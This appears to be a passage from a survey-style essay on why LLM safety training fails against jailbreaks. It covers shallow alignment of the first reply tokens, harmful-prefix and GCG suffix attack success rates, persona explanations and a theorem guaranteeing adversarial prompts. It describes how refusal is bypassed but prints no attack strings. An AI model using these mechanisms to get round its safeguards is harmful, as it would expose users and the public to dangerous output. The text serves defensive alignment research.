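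*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that, to resist suffixes of length $M$, a model needs training only on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long, which helps because long suffixes take a lot of computation to generate during training. The proof applies to simplified transformers with linear attention. In experiments on real models, attack success rose with the ratio of $\sqrt{M}$ to the training length, as the theory predicts, but this correlation is not a guarantee.

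According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), a model that refuses a complex optimised string may still answer the same request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. The paper separates two sources of error. The training prompts may poorly represent the range of possible requests, and the search for attacks on those prompts may miss the worst ones. A stronger gradient search reduces only the second error. To reduce the first, the paper proposes using a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and replies jointly, to cover more of the natural prompts that lead to harmful replies.

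Production models remain vulnerable too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. That count excludes failed attempts, so it does not give a success rate. The paper recommends larger-scale adversarial training as well as new methods.

Missing training examples cannot fully explain why these suffixes work, because random strings and slightly edited suffixes are just as unusual but seldom defeat refusal. Refusal seems to carry over to most gibberish, with exceptions that a search can find. The past-tense requests show that refusal can also fail on plain English.

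### Training that changes only the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer that begins with the token $h_1$. The probability of the answer is

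$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(\text{rest of } h \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose these two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training, so their product is 0.4. Training could reduce the product to 0.0008 by lowering the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second unchanged. The model would then appear very safe, but anything that restored the first token would bring back most of the danger.

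Qi and colleagues first showed that this shortcut exists. They gave harmful requests to base models, which have had no safety training, and began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model trained on ordinary text can already continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve a lot just by making it start one. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in the test.

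To check whether real chat models use the shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at every position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers also supplied Llama-2-7B-Chat with the start of a harmful answer. The model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40.

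Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to penalise later in the reply.

The proposed remedy is to create the missing examples artificially. In the harmless detective novel example, the reply might read "The murderer is the one who I cannot reveal the ending." The sentence is incoherent, but it teaches the model to refuse even after a bad start. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples with harmful requests, and on ordinary instructions so that its other behaviour would be preserved. The refusal came at the start of the reply half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer otherwise.

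| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, a second set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, same second set | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the order of training can also deepen the effect. A staged training order reduced the probability of unsafe tokens more than standard preference optimisation did. Between positions 20 and 100 of the reply, the average reduction was 2.7 times as large.

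A model may detect that a reply is harmful and still keep writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that when template tokens are re-inserted into a harmful reply, the model's internal signal of harm at those tokens is clearer the further the reply has progressed. If so, the shallowness of alignment has less to do with what the model has computed about the text than with how that information affects the next token.

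Shallow alignment explains why a search aimed at "Sure, here is" can be enough to obtain a complete answer. But a suffix can do more than supply the opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 still raised the success rate when they supplied an affirmative opening themselves. Some of their failed attacks also produced "Sure" and then a refusal. The suffix and its effect on the template tokens remain available to attention throughout the reply, so the suffix can keep weakening refusal after the first words.

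The remedy's results are consistent with this. After the new training, attacks that supplied the opening almost always failed, but GCG still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. Qi's team tested only one small model, and a search designed to overcome the new training might succeed more often.

### Whether a suffix changes the assistant's character

These explanations describe the model's outputs, while *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, focuses on the assistant as a character. It proposes that a language model learns during its first stage of training to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because this helps it predict text. Later training refines one character, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

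This account does not easily explain adversarial suffixes. A plea or a false claim of authority might persuade a character to break a rule, but it is hard to see why a row of brackets would make a helpful and principled character more willing to do harm. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model represents the Assistant as more likely to comply with such strings. They suggest that the strings exploit "bugs" in the language model, which then portrays the Assistant badly. Once the reply has begun with "Sure", the model continues it as a compliant character would. They compare the attack to getting an author drunk to change how a character in a story behaves.

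They draw a similar distinction for other strange errors. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, the model may be portraying a knowledgeable assistant but unable to count the letters. In both cases they attribute the failure to the model's execution, not the character's intentions. For suffixes, they state this as a belief and describe no experiment that tested it.

In a forum discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the string might have persuaded the character rather than impaired the author. Text that looks like gibberish to a person could work, for the model, as a line in the story telling the Assistant to give in to a desire to please. This explanation fits suffixes that contain readable instructions fairly well, but it is less convincing for strings that stop working when someone removes a punctuation mark.

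An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by measuring the Assistant's character before the reply begins, because after the first compliant words the model would have evidence of a compliant Assistant on either account. Marks and colleagues describe research that found directions in a model's vectors for traits such as malice and excessive agreeableness. Researchers could measure the vectors along these directions at the last template token, once with a suffix and once with a readable text that persuades the model to comply. They could also add the suffix to harmless questions. A persuaded Assistant should show the same new trait in many situations, for example by agreeing with a user's false statements. If the suffix had only disrupted the portrayal, refusal should weaken without a consistent change in character.

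Measuring the vector alone would not be enough, because a fault in the model could also activate a trait direction by accident. Behaviour on harmless questions is therefore the more useful test. Some of the suffixes that Zhao's team studied in 2024 made answers to harmless questions repetitive or similar to computer code. Neither change looks much like a new personality, but the team chose those suffixes for their visible effects and did not measure the Assistant's traits.

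### A theorem on adversarial prompts

The idea of a model as a collection of characters also appears in a mathematical argument that some adversarial prompts will always remain. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probabilities that a model gives to text as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+.$$

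Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved source of text, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good).

The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than zero. The average score of sentences from $P_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable, which means that for text $s$ of any length drawn from $P_-$,

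$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_-(\text{next sentence} \mid s)}{P_+(\text{next sentence} \mid s)}\right] > \beta$$

for some fixed $\beta > 0$, where the average is over sentences from $P_-$.

Under these assumptions, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The prompt needs a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

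sentences. The prompt works by giving evidence about which source is producing the text. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 3$, this is a factor of about 20, so five sentences can turn odds of one in a million into odds of about three to one.

Making bad behaviour rarer therefore increases the length the proof requires, but slowly. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives just under six sentences. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, it gives just over eight. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's message also increases the required length. So does choosing the best of $n$ replies, but only by an amount proportional to $\log n$.

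Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to display the unwanted behaviour and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour worsened after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. Based on signs in their results, they also conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

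The theorem does little to explain why suffixes are unreadable, because its prompts are ordinary sentences in the style of the ill-behaved source. It also assumes that the model contains a source of bad text that stays bad and remains distinct as the prompt gets longer. This condition is stronger than a tiny probability of a bad sentence, and it is hard to verify in a real model.

The existence of a prompt also does not imply that an attacker can find it easily. The proof draws sentences from a component that nobody can access directly, although the fine-tuned copy was an effective substitute in the experiment. An input filter might easily catch several sentences of openly bad behaviour, and the theorem covers only a model with fixed weights, not a service with filters around it. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory. The theorem also concerns only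 the next sentence, which need not contain an accurate answer to a dangerous question.

### Worst-case search and ordinary use

Even if some suffixes will always work, they may reveal little about how a model normally behaves. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of a harmful reply to input $x$. An ordinary safety test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{users}}[q(x)],$$

the average over the kinds of messages that people send. A suffix search looks for an input where $q(x)$ is as high as possible. The average can be almost zero while the maximum is close to one. If only one string in $10^{50}$ defeated refusal, nobody would type one by accident.

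This difference supports a reassuring view of what a suffix shows about a model's values. Finding the string took a long search, and the harmful aim came from the person running it. On Marks and colleagues' account, the result does not even show that the Assistant character is willing to do harm. People also behave badly when drugged or deceived, and their friends don't usually conclude that their ordinary kindness was false.

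The comparison with people is limited because drugging a person affects only that person, while a string that works on a model works on every copy of it. One attacker can run the search, and many others can use the result on new requests. A company that offers a chatbot to the public will therefore face the worst case in ordinary operation. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) makes a related criticism of standard safety benchmarks. Because they use a fixed list of prompts, they don't measure the risk from users who search systematically, adapting their attempts to the model's replies.

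Refusal can also weaken without an attacker, through changes that have nothing to do with harm. This is a further objection, because refusal should survive such changes if it came from something that strongly shaped the model's behaviour in general. Lin's team weakened it by mistake with a space. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless task of summarising conversations, and its rate of harmful replies to a set of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how far training could change the first five tokens of a reply, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned the task almost as well.

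These failures still required a harmful request, so they do not show that the models would do harm unprompted. They also varied between models, and the same summarising task raised Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. But the failures are better evidence than a GCG suffix that refusal can be a thin layer of learned behaviour, because nobody had to search through hundreds of thousands of strings to produce them.
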